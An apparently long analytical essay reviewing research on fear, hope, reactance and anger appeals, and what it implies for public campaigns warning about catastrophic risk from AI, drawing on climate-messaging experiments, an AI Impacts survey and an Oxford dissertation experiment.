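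Reactance can also work in a campaigner's favour. An office worker whose employer makes her use AI has already lost some freedom, and might welcome a message that criticises the companies that make it.

### Disagreement and distrust

Suppose three people are irritated by an email that says "You must demand a halt to AI now", and delete it. A retired engineer thinks the argument about extinction is flawed, a student dislikes being told what to do, and a nurse suspects that the sender wants donations. Only the student shows reactance. Rewriting the order as an invitation might persuade her, but the engineer needs a better argument, and the nurse needs a sender with nothing to gain.

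All three could get the same reactance score, because they are all annoyed and have critical thoughts. Kim, Levine and Allen found that insults and poor arguments also produce anger and negative thoughts together, and *The Intertwined Model of Reactance for Resistance and Persuasive Boomerang* confirmed this in a second experiment. Researchers therefore also need the questions about freedom, but even those can mislead. The nurse would agree with one standard item, "The message tried to manipulate me". A better test would randomly give people the same argument from the same sender, phrased as either a command or a suggestion. If the command did worse, the wording would be the cause, whatever people said about their feelings.

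Dillard, Meczkowski and Yang (2018) note in *Defensive Reactions to Threatening Health Messages* that surprisingly few studies have examined how the different ways of rejecting a warning relate to one another. An AI campaigner who sees only angry replies can't tell whether her tone, evidence or reputation is at fault.

### Boomerang effects in climate messages

People who resist a message may simply keep their old opinion. Two climate studies are usually cited as evidence that alarming messages about a shared danger can also have a boomerang effect, moving people away from the view the message promotes.

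Feinberg and Willer's *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011) proposed that dire warnings about global warming threaten people's belief that the world is just and orderly. People who believe the world is fair find it hard to accept that innocent children will suffer for their grandparents' emissions, so some deny the warming instead. Human extinction would be even harder to reconcile with that belief.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes an experiment in which 97 Berkeley undergraduates rated statements such as "I am confident that justice always prevails over injustice" and then read an article on global warming. Every version began with the same facts from the United Nations climate panel. Half ended with apocalyptic consequences and half with possible solutions, such as new technology to cut emissions. Students who read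 the dire ending became more sceptical about global warming, especially if they believed strongly in a just world. Those who read about solutions became less sceptical.

The two endings differed in both fear and efficacy, so the experiment can't show that fear caused the result. A frightening ending that also described solutions might have done as well as the hopeful one. Feinberg and Willer partly acknowledge this when they conclude that fear appeals can backfire "especially when not coupled with a clear solution".

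In their other experiment, 45 adults unscrambled sentences before watching a video in which global warming endangers children. For half of them, the sentences were about justice, such as "prevails justice always". This group came away more sceptical and less willing to reduce their own emissions than the other group. Because everyone watched the video, the experiment tests whether thinking about justice changes how people respond to it, but not whether watching it is worse than watching nothing. With about 22 people in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more. Feinberg, Willer and two colleagues later called the original studies underpowered and said that their results needed reassessing (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021, *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*).

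The other study, *Boomerang Effects in Science Communication* (Hart and Nisbet, 2012), is better designed to detect a boomerang because one group read nothing. It recruited 240 adults at a shopping mall in rural New York State. Two-thirds read a news story, illustrated with photographs of eight farmers, saying that climate change could spread diseases such as West Nile virus among people who work outdoors. Some read that the farmers lived nearby, and others read that the same farmers lived in Georgia or France. Everyone then rated their support for government action on climate change.

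Neither story changed average support, but Democrats who read one became more supportive. Among Republicans, the story about nearby farmers had no effect, while the one about distant farmers lowered support compared with reading nothing. Based on the published coefficients, the distant story lowered support by roughly 0.4 standard deviations among typical Republicans and raised it by about as much among committed Democrats.

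Hart and Nisbet attribute this to motivated reasoning, in which people interpret information to fit what they already believe. Republicans felt they had less in common with distant farmers, which gave them a reason to discount the story. They may also simply have found the story less credible, which would be ordinary disagreement. The result rests on few people, with 80 participants in each group, of whom probably only about 25 were Republicans. Hart and Nisbet measured policy preferences, not votes or letters.

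Extinction has no distant victims, so a message about it can't produce this contrast. The partisan reaction could carry over to AI, but Trump and Harris voters differ much less about AI than about climate change. That could change now that President Trump has refused to slow AI, because party leaders help teach voters which opinions belong to their side.

Later work on climate messages gives little reason to expect large effects in either direction. In 2018 Skurka and colleagues found that a threatening climate message increased young adults' perception of risk and their intention to take part in activism. When Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same materials, neither increase reappeared (*Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*). Fear appeals don't backfire on average, so two small climate studies are not enough to predict that alarming messages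 about AI will backfire.

### When arguments for AI risk lowered people's estimates

The clearest apparent boomerang effect in messaging about AI comes from a 2024 survey, described in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran the survey informally to see which arguments the American public found convincing. The survey included about 570 people in four rounds, 500 of them in the main round.

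Participants first estimated how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity "substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven texts, said whether they understood it, commented on it and rated from 1 to 5 how compelling it was. Finally, they estimated the likelihood again.

In the first round, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. If people were equally likely to move either way, a split this lopsided would occur about 1% of the time. Many of those who lowered their estimates called the argument fairly compelling.

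The apparent boomerang effect in the first round may be due to the counter-arguments listed under each argument. When the researchers removed these lists, estimates rose overall. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same, for an average increase of about 1.3 percentage points.

The most likely explanation for the first round is therefore that the counter-arguments persuaded people. In reactance, readers come up with their own objections because they feel pushed, but here the researchers supplied the objections, and readers who found them convincing had good reason to lower their estimates. This explanation is uncertain because only 40 people took part in the first round, and the researchers compared separate rounds instead of randomly assigning people to a version. They also never asked participants whether they felt angry or pressured.

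The increase in the main round is also weak evidence. With 100 people moving up and 75 moving down, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time. The researchers also included a control text presented as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it actually argued that AI might contribute greatly to music production. This text was among the three least effective at raising estimates, but among the three that people rated most compelling. How compelling people find an argument is therefore a poor guide to whether it changes their minds about the danger.

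| Feature of the survey | How it could change estimates without any boomerang |
|---|---|
| Counter-arguments under each text | Readers accept some of them |
| A slider for giving the estimate | People can't find the same spot twice |
| A text saying that experts put the risk at, for example, 5% | Readers who started higher move towards 5% |

The last row may explain why the text on expert opinion did worst, although campaigners rely heavily on experts. People's initial estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%, so most started above 5%. A reader of the survey suggested this explanation, which is plausible. The ranking of the texts is mostly noise, because only about 45 people read each one, but the texts that raised estimates most were about human processes getting out of hand, such as people using catastrophic tools, followed by those about AI systems as hostile agents.

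The first round may still be the more realistic test, because people usually hear warnings about AI along with replies from critics. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* provides some evidence that warnings can persuade people in that setting. The Harvard event included a talk and a two-sided conversation, and the audience's median estimate of existential risk from AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%. People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their views more. Everyone there had chosen to come, so other audiences may respond differently.

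### The charge that warnings are marketing

Critics can dismiss a warning without answering its argument by saying that the speaker profits from it. In April 2026 Sam Altman made this charge against Anthropic, which had given only a few organisations access to its model Claude Mythos because the model could find security flaws. According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), he compared Anthropic's messaging to telling people that you had nearly dropped a bomb on them and adding that "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". Punto Informatico's *Sam Altman accusa Anthropic* notes that Altman himself had repeatedly spoken of existential risk and signed letters about human extinction.

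HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe* reported that, in the same interview, Altman said catastrophist talk about AI had not helped and suggested that Anthropic was partly to blame for an attack on his home. Like the marketing charge, the label "doomer" directs attention to the kind of person who gives the warning. Using it can express reactance, since attacking the messenger is one way to restore a threatened freedom, but people who have weighed the arguments and rejected them also use the word.

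The charge that AI warnings are marketing came back after the September warnings. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning can be sincere and still work as an advertisement. Anthropic and OpenAI both hope to go public, and investors may conclude that a technology able to end civilisation can also do office work. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that AI researchers without ties to the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, over half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. He adds that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote.

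Alexander's evidence is a good answer to the claim that the companies invented the danger. It doesn't refute Serazio's argument that the warnings help sales whether or not anyone intends them to. But even if Serazio is right, that is no reason to think the danger is smaller.

Alexander also distinguishes several versions of the charge, each of which would affect a different belief. If companies exaggerate the danger to make their products look powerful, readers should think the threat is smaller. If they talk about extinction to distract from present harms such as plagiarism, readers may still believe in the threat but rank it lower. If they want rules that only big companies can meet, readers may accept the danger and reject the remedy. More evidence of danger from campaigners would not address this last motive, which Altman hinted at when he said that some people had long wanted to keep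 AI in the hands of a smaller group.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether the marketing charge or the word "doomer" lowers belief in AI risk. In the Politico poll, about as many Americans attributed the warnings to marketing as saw little or no risk to humanity. The two groups may largely overlap, but that wouldn't show that the charge had persuaded anyone. People who already think the danger is imaginary may see marketing as the obvious reason company heads keep talking about it.

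Researchers could test the effect of calling AI warnings a sales pitch by showing everyone the same warning and giving a random half a short article that makes this charge. They would need about 390 people in each group to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Campaigners could answer the charge by citing independent experts, but telling people that many researchers see a 10% chance of catastrophe could lower the estimates of those who thought it was higher.

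## Hope compared with fear

People who doubt that fear works often advise campaigners to offer hope instead. That advice is hard to judge without knowing what the hope is for. A campaigner could write that a treaty can still prevent human extinction from AI, that the AI companies have the danger under control, or that AI will cure cancer. All three messages are hopeful, but only the treaty message gives readers a reason to write to their senators.

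Psychologists who study appraisals, the judgements of a situation that give rise to emotions, define hope more narrowly than everyday speech does. In their account, people feel hope about a future they want when they think it is possible but not certain. Optimism is the expectation that things will turn out well, and an optimist who is certain of a good outcome does not feel hope in this sense. Someone who gives humanity a 10% chance of surviving superintelligence is a pessimist but can still hope for survival and work for it.

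Reassurance lowers perceived threat by presenting the danger as small. A hope appeal presents a future people want as within reach. It can leave perceived threat unchanged while strengthening people's belief that they can avert the danger.

### Chadwick's theory of persuasive hope

Worthington's *Hope Appeals* explains the main theory of hope appeals, which the communication researcher Amy Chadwick developed. In this theory, the message presents an opportunity and recommends an action. Readers judge whether the outcome matters to them, fits their goals, is possible and would make the future better. They also judge response efficacy and self-efficacy, as in Witte's model. They feel hope only if they see a real opportunity and believe that the action would work and that they can take it.

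Worthington's example is a message asking people in Utqiaġvik, a town in northern Alaska, to turn off their porch lights so that everyone can see the night sky. Someone in Texas might agree that this would work and still feel no hope, because the sky over Utqiaġvik doesn't matter to them. A resident who cares about the sky but thinks one dark porch makes no difference would not feel hope either. A hope appeal therefore needs a believable remedy just as much as a fear appeal does.

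Chadwick wrote sample passages on climate change for each of the judgements. To make a better climate seem possible, she told readers that billions of people were already using less energy and hot water. To connect it with their goals, she told students that simple changes would save them at least $500 a year. A campaigner on AI has no similar saving to offer, and may also find it harder to describe a better future, since preventing extinction would mostly leave the world as it is.

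A communicator could promise the benefits of AI developed safely, such as new medicines. But AI companies advertise the same benefits, and a reader attracted by the medicines may want AI sooner. The communicator would have to explain why slower development is more likely to produce those benefits.

Worthington says the theory is relatively new and its claims need more research. The theory predicts attention, interest and intentions, which don't always lead to action. A dissertation on climate change, *Communicating Hope about Societal Issues*, adapts the idea to shared problems by adding collective efficacy and reasons to think people will try to solve the problem and succeed. This version suits AI better, since readers are more likely to doubt people's ability to solve the problem together than their own ability to write a letter.

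### Fear followed by hope

Robin Nabi and Jessica Myrick argue in *Uplifting Fear Appeals* (2018) that an effective fear appeal already evokes hope, because the part about the danger causes fear and the part about the remedy causes hope. They tested this with data from two earlier studies of sun-protection messages. In both, the link between hope and people's intentions depended on their self-efficacy, even after Nabi and Myrick controlled for the four beliefs in Witte's model. Hope also predicted intentions by itself, but less consistently. In Penn State's *Fear and Hoping*, Myrick advises communicators to offer people possible solutions rather than leave them afraid.

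*Hope in the Depths of Despair* reports a similar experiment on HPV, a virus that causes genital warts. Participants read about the infection and then about how well the vaccine works. Those who had more faith in the vaccine felt more hope, especially if they saw the infection as a serious threat. People who felt more hope were more likely to intend to protect themselves. This makes sense, because news of a cure means little to someone who isn't worried about the disease. Likewise, learning that inspectors could find hidden data centres would give little hope to a reader who has never worried about superintelligence.

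Neither work shows that fear followed by hope is the best order. Everyone in the HPV experiment read about the danger first, so it couldn't compare orders. Both works also relied on self-reported hope, which the researchers couldn't assign at random. Someone who already planned to get vaccinated may feel more hopeful for that reason. The actions were individual, whereas a study of AI warnings would need to measure collective efficacy.

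### The Oxford experiment

Only one experiment seems to have compared fearful and hopeful warnings about AI catastrophe. Johanna Roniger ran it in about 2023 for her master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles she had written. All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if people misused them or lost control of them. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope, the order that Nabi and Myrick's work suggests.

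| What Roniger measured | What she found |
|---|---|
| Perceived risk of an existential catastrophe | The fearful article raised it most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | All three articles raised it, with no significant differences among them |
| Support for a six-month pause on some AI development | The fearful article raised it most |
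| Intention to read and talk about AI risks in the next six months | The fearful and hopeful articles both raised it slightly |

The fearful article had a large effect on perceived risk. Of those who read it, 9% called the risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who called it extremely low was a third of the control group's. If the article had moved everybody's opinion by the same amount, the increase from 2% to 9% would mean a shift of about 0.7 standard deviations, more than twice the average effect of a fear appeal. However, this compares reading an article with reading none, and each group had about 300 people, so the 2% is only about six people.

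The fearful article raised perceived risk even though readers found it less credible than the other articles. According to Roniger's analysis, it did so mainly by frightening people, and its lower credibility reduced the effect. An equally frightening but more believable article, for instance one that admits uncertainty, might raise perceived risk further.

Support for regulation, by contrast, was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences among the three articles could easily be due to chance. People who felt more afraid were also more supportive, whichever article they had read. Roniger attributes at least part of the hopeful article's success to its readers thinking that regulation would be more effective and finding the article more credible. Her results suggest that fear raises concern, but they are only weak evidence that hope raises support for regulation. They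 are better evidence that belief in the remedy matters, whatever the tone of the message.

Hope reduced support for a pause, and fear increased it. The hopeful article described work already under way, and readers who think this work is going well have less reason to want an emergency halt. Hope for one remedy can therefore reduce support for another. A campaigner for independent safety testing can say that testing has improved, but a campaigner for a halt has to explain why better testing isn't enough.

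The mixed article, which moved from fear to hope, wasn't clearly the best on any measure. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.23 standard deviations between two groups, so the mixed article could still have a small advantage. No group read the hopeful part first, so the experiment can't show whether the order of fear and hope mattered.

The main weakness is that Roniger used a single article for each emotion, and she agreed with a commenter on her results that the articles must have differed in other ways too. To deal with this, she asked people which emotions they had felt and included the answers in her analysis. But readers who were already worried about AI would probably have felt more afraid and also been readier to support a pause. Asking about their opinions beforehand could have separated those opinions from the article's effect, and she suggested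 this for future work.

She also wrote that she had tested too many things without robust hypotheses and had struggled to choose the right analysis. If a researcher runs 20 independent tests of effects that don't exist, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will look statistically significant. The result on perceived risk is the most trustworthy, because every question about existential risk showed the same pattern. The small effects on intentions to read and talk are less certain.

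By the autumn of 2026, Americans had heard far more warnings about AI than they had in 2023, so another frightening article might have changed their perception of the risk much less. The experiment also measured opinions just after people read the article, and it didn't offer them an action to take, such as writing to a senator.

### When good news weakens motivation

Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, tested the kind of hope that comes from news of progress on climate change. Global carbon emissions had not grown in 2014, for the first time in 40 years, and they gave 431 people an optimistic, a pessimistic or a neutral message about how fast the world was cutting emissions. Readers of the optimistic message felt less at risk and less distressed than readers of the pessimistic one, and were less motivated to help reduce emissions. The researchers had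 thought good news might also strengthen people's belief that action works, which would have made up for some of this, but they found no such effect.

This result doesn't count against hope appeals in Chadwick's sense, because a message saying that emissions have stopped growing is closer to reassurance. It describes an improvement that is happening without the reader's help. The comparison with the pessimistic message also doesn't show whether the good news lowered motivation or the bad news raised it.

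For AI, the nearest equivalents are headlines such as reports that company heads have endorsed a slowdown or that the United States and China have agreed to talk. Reporting such successes may make a treaty seem more achievable, but Hornsey and Fielding's results suggest that readers may also conclude that the danger is passing. To avoid this, campaigners could say in the same message what the talks have not yet achieved and what readers can do about it.

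Two 2013 surveys from the American polling project Climate Change in the American Mind help to separate useful hope from complacency. In the first, researchers asked people who accepted that the world was warming what made them hopeful or doubtful that anyone could reduce it. Among the 435 who answered the question about hope, the most common response (17%) was that they had none. Others mentioned people making an effort (16%) or growing awareness (15%). The most common doubt (25%) was that other people didn't care enough, while only 6% said it was too late.

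In the second survey, the researchers turned these answers into statements and asked 1,310 people whether they agreed. They distinguished four attitudes and tested how well each predicted support for climate policies and willingness to take political action, such as writing to officials or signing a petition. The coefficients below show the strength of each link after allowing for the other three attitudes.

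| Attitude | Typical statement | Policy support | Political action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive hope | Humanity will rise to the occasion | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| False hope | Science and technology will solve it, so there is no need to worry | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| Constructive doubt | Most people are unwilling to act | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Fatalistic doubt | It is already too late | −0.25 | −0.29 |

People with constructive hope, who thought humanity could solve the problem, were more willing to act, and so were people who doubted that others were doing their part. Constructive hope was also more strongly linked to political action among people with more of this doubt. This supports telling people that a treaty is possible but won't happen without more pressure.

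The negative coefficients are less useful for AI. Most of the false hope and fatalistic statements were about nature or God, such as that nature will take care of global warming or that humans can't fight Mother Nature. People who think warming is natural would agree with both and have no reason to support limits on carbon, so these scales probably measure scepticism as well as hope and fatalism. People don't generally think of AI as a natural process, but the belief that technology will solve global warming closely resembles the belief that AI companies' engineers will make their systems safe.

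The surveys can't show whether hope leads to action or action leads to hope. In interviews at a climate march, some participants said they had felt no hope until they saw how many others had come. Others still had no hope and were marching out of duty. Hope may therefore be partly a result of taking part, in which case campaigners could create it by showing newcomers how many others have joined.

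### A doom message in 63 countries

In the largest comparison of climate messages, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 ways of moving people to act, chosen from proposals by behavioural scientists. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. The study ran from July 2022 to July 2023 with 59,440 people in 63 countries, and a control group read a passage from a literary text instead.

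Everyone then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a fact about food and carbon emissions on social media. Finally, they could do up to eight pages of a tedious task, picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for one real tree per completed page.

The doom message increased sharing the most, by 12.1% compared with the control group, and did so even among people who doubted climate change. But it reduced the number of trees people planted, and it lowered support for climate policies among people with low to moderate belief in climate change.

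It is unclear whether gloom caused the drop in tree planting. Three other interventions also reduced it, including an invitation to work together and a task of writing a letter to a child who would read it in the future. These interventions also took the longest, so people may have run out of time or patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each one took, some negative effects remained, but five of the other interventions now raised tree planting. They also suggest that vivid consequences may make planting a few trees seem futile. About half of participants completed all eight pages, so no message could have made them do more.

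The tree-planting task is also a poor model of action on AI. Each completed page planted a tree regardless of what others did, so participants could be sure that their effort counted, while someone who writes to a senator can't be. People made hopeless by a doom message might do even less in politics than in this task, or they might prefer political action because small private efforts seem futile.

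The doom message's effect on policy support is more relevant. It reduced support for climate policies only among people whose belief in climate change was below about 65 out of 100, a small part of a sample that averaged 85.7. In the September 2026 poll for Politico, nearly half of Americans saw a moderate or smaller risk of AI destroying humanity. If a doom message about AI repelled people with similar doubts, it would repel a larger part of its audience. But many people who doubt the danger from AI have thought about it only briefly, and they may be easier to persuade than climate sceptics, many of whom had heard and rejected such messages for years.

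The intervention closest to a hope appeal gave people evidence that collective action works. It raised support for climate policies among those who believed in climate change at least modestly, and raised belief among some who doubted it. But even the best interventions raised belief by only 2.3 points out of 100 and policy support by 2.6. In a linked study, neither academics nor the public could accurately predict how the interventions would affect tree planting in the United States, so campaigners have reason to distrust their intuitions about hope and fear.

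### Imagining good and bad futures

A later American experiment compared the two directly. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, randomly assigned 7,624 adults to one of 17 interventions or a control group. In four of these interventions, people imagined a future and wrote about it. The future was either a bad one that followed from failing to address climate change or a good one that followed from action, and people imagined either themselves or a fictional character living in it. About 375 people did each version.

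Of the 17 interventions, imagining oneself in the bad future raised intentions to act the most. Six interventions raised them significantly, including the version of the bad future with a fictional character, but neither version of the good future did. The actions ranged from eating vegan meals to volunteering, donating and contacting representatives. Imagining one's own bad future raised intentions for both individual and collective actions, and it made people more afraid and angrier.

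Fear did not account for the whole effect, however. Writing a letter to a child came a close second, and it made people angrier but also more hopeful and determined. People imagining the bad future also knew that it was preventable, and the questions that followed listed specific things they could do, so the exercise combined fear with remedies, roughly as Witte would recommend.

Another result is harder to fit into her model. Telling people how much various actions reduce emissions made them think those actions were more effective, but did not make them intend to do more. Imagining a bad future for themselves raised people's intentions without changing their views of what the actions would achieve. Sinclair and colleagues conclude that changing beliefs about effectiveness may be neither necessary nor sufficient for motivating action. However, they asked participants what would happen if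 many people acted, so they didn't measure whether participants expected many people to act.

The experiment measured intentions. Its result was significant for the bad future and not for the good one, but that doesn't prove that their effects differ. With 375 people in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.2 standard deviations or more. In another experiment, described in Climate Outreach's *Hope, fear and the Extinction Rebellion*, people watched either hopeful or fearful climate videos, and the two groups did not differ in their reported behaviour or advocacy. *Can you picture it* (Troy et al., 2025) describes the choice between threatening and positive climate messages as actively debated among scholars.

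### Positive visions of AI

Several organisations that warn about AI also promote pictures of a good future. Some of their language comes from the philosophers Toby Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who proposed the term "existential hope" in 2015 as a counterpart to existential risk. The term means the chance of an event that would make humanity's long-term future far better than people had expected. The Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit that promotes advanced technology, runs a programme called Existential Hope, which has a podcast where researchers describe the futures they would like to see.

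The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, held a contest in 2022 for detailed and hopeful descriptions of a 2045 in which human-level AI already exists. The institute's then communications director wanted to improve media narratives about extreme threats so that society would become more willing to support measures against them, according to *Georgiana Gilgallon*, a profile of her published by CSER, a research centre at Cambridge.

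*The AI Doc*, a documentary released in cinemas in 2026, combines fear and hope. Its co-director Daniel Roher interviews people who expect a catastrophe, people who expect abundance and the heads of several AI companies. The film's subtitle is *Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*. An apocaloptimist thinks that AI could turn out very badly or very well and that people can still influence the outcome, an attitude close to hope as appraisal researchers define it.

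Supporters of positive visions sometimes cite mental contrasting, a technique in which people imagine a future they want and then the obstacles in the way. It has helped people pursue personal goals, which they can usually reach by their own effort. For shared problems, Mortreux, Barnett and colleagues (2025) propose a theoretical model in *Hope as an enabler of climate change adaptation*, in which hope spurs action when people have identified both a goal and a pathway to it. Most people would accept using AI to cure major diseases as a goal, but a vision that leaves out how to get there safely gives them no reason to write to a senator, and may make them impatient with anyone who wants to slow AI down.

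However, a vision can include a pathway. Entrants in the 2022 contest had to provide a timeline showing how the world reached 2045. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, argues that companies should build powerful, controllable AI tools rather than superintelligence. His argument is closer to a hope appeal than a picture of abundance is, because he offers readers a policy to support as well as many of AI's benefits.

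No published experiment seems to have tested whether hopeful visions make people more willing to support AI safety measures. In the closest work, University of Zurich researchers tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. Neuroscience News reports that they ran three experiments in which 10,800 people saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, its immediate effects on society or its potential benefits. Participants were more worried about immediate harms than about humanity's survival. The headlines about benefits weren't hope appeals, because they didn't present the benefits as something readers could help bring about.

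Researchers could test visions by giving four groups the same short warning about extinction. One group would read nothing more, and another would read that companies and governments were already dealing with the problem. A third would read a description of a good life in 2045, and a fourth would read the same description plus an account of the treaty that made it possible. Everyone would then say how much they supported the treaty and whether they wanted AI to advance faster. If the vision without the treaty made people want faster AI, campaigners would know not to use it alone. The experiment would need 1,560 people, with 390 in each group, which is again enough to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

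*The AI Doc* is harder to test because people choose whether to see it, and those who do are probably more interested in AI. A polling firm could send free tickets to a random half of a large panel and ask everyone a month later what they thought of AI and whether they had written to a representative. It would have to compare everyone who received tickets, including the many who never used them, with everyone who didn't. Otherwise the results would reflect what kind of person goes to see a film about AI.

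## Anger and collective action

In the American experiment on imagined climate futures, people who pictured themselves in the bad future became angrier as well as more afraid. Anger may therefore explain some of the effects that researchers credit to fear. Witte counted angry protest as a sign that a warning had failed, but psychologists who study social movements try to explain why people protest, and they have found that anger is one of the best predictors.

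### How anger differs from fear

People can fear anything that might hurt them, but they need someone to blame before they get angry. *Meta-Analysis of Anger and Persuasion* (Walter, Tukachinsky and colleagues, 2018) attributes anger to the judgement that somebody has unfairly blocked a goal, insulted oneself or one's group, or broken a rule. An asteroid heading for Earth would frighten people, but it wouldn't anger them unless they learned that a government had known about it for years and kept quiet.

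Fear tends to make people withdraw, whereas anger tends to make them confront whoever is responsible. Walter and colleagues cite a national survey in which anger, but not fear, predicted more demanding political participation, such as going to a rally rather than wearing a button. They also cite an experiment in which people angry about domestic terrorism read a story about policy on it more carefully than people afraid of it.

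Anger may not lead people to want what a campaign wants. After attacks from abroad such as those of 11 September 2001, populations become more militaristic and conservative, and WashU's *Research shows anger, not fear, shifts political beliefs* reports that anger drives this change more than fear does. An American angry with China about AI may want to win the race, while one angry with AI companies may want a law to restrain them.

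Deliberately provoking anger has had modest results. Walter and colleagues pooled 55 experimental comparisons, with 6,805 people, in which researchers tried to make some participants angry. Anger had a weak effect on behaviour (r = 0.15, or a d of about 0.3, close to the average for fear appeals) and no significant effect on attitudes (−0.03) or intentions (0.06). The effect on behaviour may be partly due to chance, since it was only just significant (p = 0.04) and it would be odd for anger to change what people do without changing what they intend. Or anger may get people to act on opinions they already hold. Similarly, most of the extra signatures in the British petition experiment came from people who already agreed.

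Anger had more effect when it came from the subject of the message, when the arguments were strong and when the message told people they could do something effective. Strong arguments made a difference only at lower levels of anger. If the same is true of messages about AI, a weak argument may persuade furious readers as easily as a strong one.

### Why people protest

The standard account of protest comes from *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008), which pooled results from 182 samples. In its model, people take part in collective action because they think their group suffers an injustice, believe the group can put it right together (collective efficacy), and identify with the group. The table shows how strongly each of these was associated with collective action. It also separates grievances about a particular event, such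 as a rise in tuition fees, from structural ones, such as discrimination against an ethnic minority.

| Predictor | Typical statement | All samples (r) | Particular event (r) | Structural (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injustice | The way they treat us is unfair | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Efficacy | Together we can change this | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Identity | I feel strong ties with this group | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

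Measures of anger, resentment and dissatisfaction about an injustice had a correlation of 0.49 with collective action, compared with 0.34 for judgements that something was unfair. If anger and willingness to act both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.49 means that about 66% of people who are angrier than average are also more willing than average to act, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

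These correlations are equivalent to a d of 0.7 or more, but that doesn't mean anger is more than twice as persuasive as a fear appeal. Van Zomeren and colleagues mostly compared people who were already angry with people who weren't, whereas the fear-appeal studies, like the 55 comparisons on anger, measured a message's effect on people who saw it. People who are angry about an issue have often cared about it for years. Across the three predictors, correlations were also weaker with behaviour (0.21 to 0.30) than with intentions (0.36 or 0.37).

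In this model, identity also works through the other two predictors. In the 27 samples that measured all three, identity had a direct link of 0.21 with collective action. It also had a link of 0.26 with injustice and 0.19 with efficacy, each of which had a link of 0.28 with collective action. Multiplying along each route and adding up gives

0.21 + (0.26 × 0.28) + (0.19 × 0.28) ≈ 0.34,

so a little over a third of identity's total effect runs through injustice and efficacy. A woman who thinks of herself as a nurse first is quicker to see a pay cut for nurses as unfair, and more inclined to think that nurses can reverse it.

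This research concerns shared problems and political remedies, so it should carry over to AI better than studies of sunscreen do. But these groups were mostly protesting about a disadvantage they already had or could see coming, while extinction is a prediction that many people doubt. Extinction would also harm everyone, which makes it difficult to appeal to group identity. Nurses can compare their treatment with doctors', but humanity has no such comparison group, and the executives whom campaigners blame would die too. Campaigners might do better to build an identity around the movement itself. Identifying with a movement or as an activist correlated at 0.43 with collective action, compared with 0.34 for identifying with the disadvantaged group.

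### Anger without a remedy

The anger activism model, published by the communication researcher Monique Turner in 2007, holds that anger produces constructive action only in people with a sense of efficacy, the belief that they can do something about the cause of their anger. The model divides an audience into four groups, which the table illustrates with invented examples.

| Anger | Efficacy | What the model predicts | Example |
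|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Agrees and is willing to act | A nurse who is furious with AI companies and thinks Congress could stop them |
| High | Low | Agrees but doubts she can change anything | A programmer who is just as furious but thinks the companies own Congress |
| Low | High | Feels capable but thinks the issue unimportant | A retired lobbyist who could get a bill passed but isn't bothered by AI |
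| Low | Low | Isn't interested | A student who rarely thinks about AI or politics |

The model resembles Witte's, with anger in place of threat. Both models imply that a campaigner should give the programmer evidence that Congress sometimes defies large companies, and that making her angrier would not help.

The evidence for the model is mixed. *Anger, Efficacy, and Message Processing* varied anger and efficacy in an experiment with 140 people. Angrier people thought harder about the message, and this thinking, anger and efficacy all strengthened their intentions to act. But with about 35 people in each of the four groups, the experiment could reliably detect an interaction between anger and efficacy only if it was at least about 0.95 standard deviations. *Examining the rage donation trend*, a national survey of 1,275 people about activism and giving money, found partial support for the model.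 Efficacy predicted people's answers better than anger did, just as it mattered more than threat in the health experiments.

### Whom people blame for AI

The 2023 statement warned of extinction without accusing anyone, and the campaign group PauseAI also rests its case mainly on danger. By contrast, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic accused the company of "gambling with our lives." That accusation presents the danger as an injustice, a risk that a few people are imposing on everyone else. It also presents the wrong as happening now, so someone who thinks extinction unlikely can still resent a company for taking the chance without asking.

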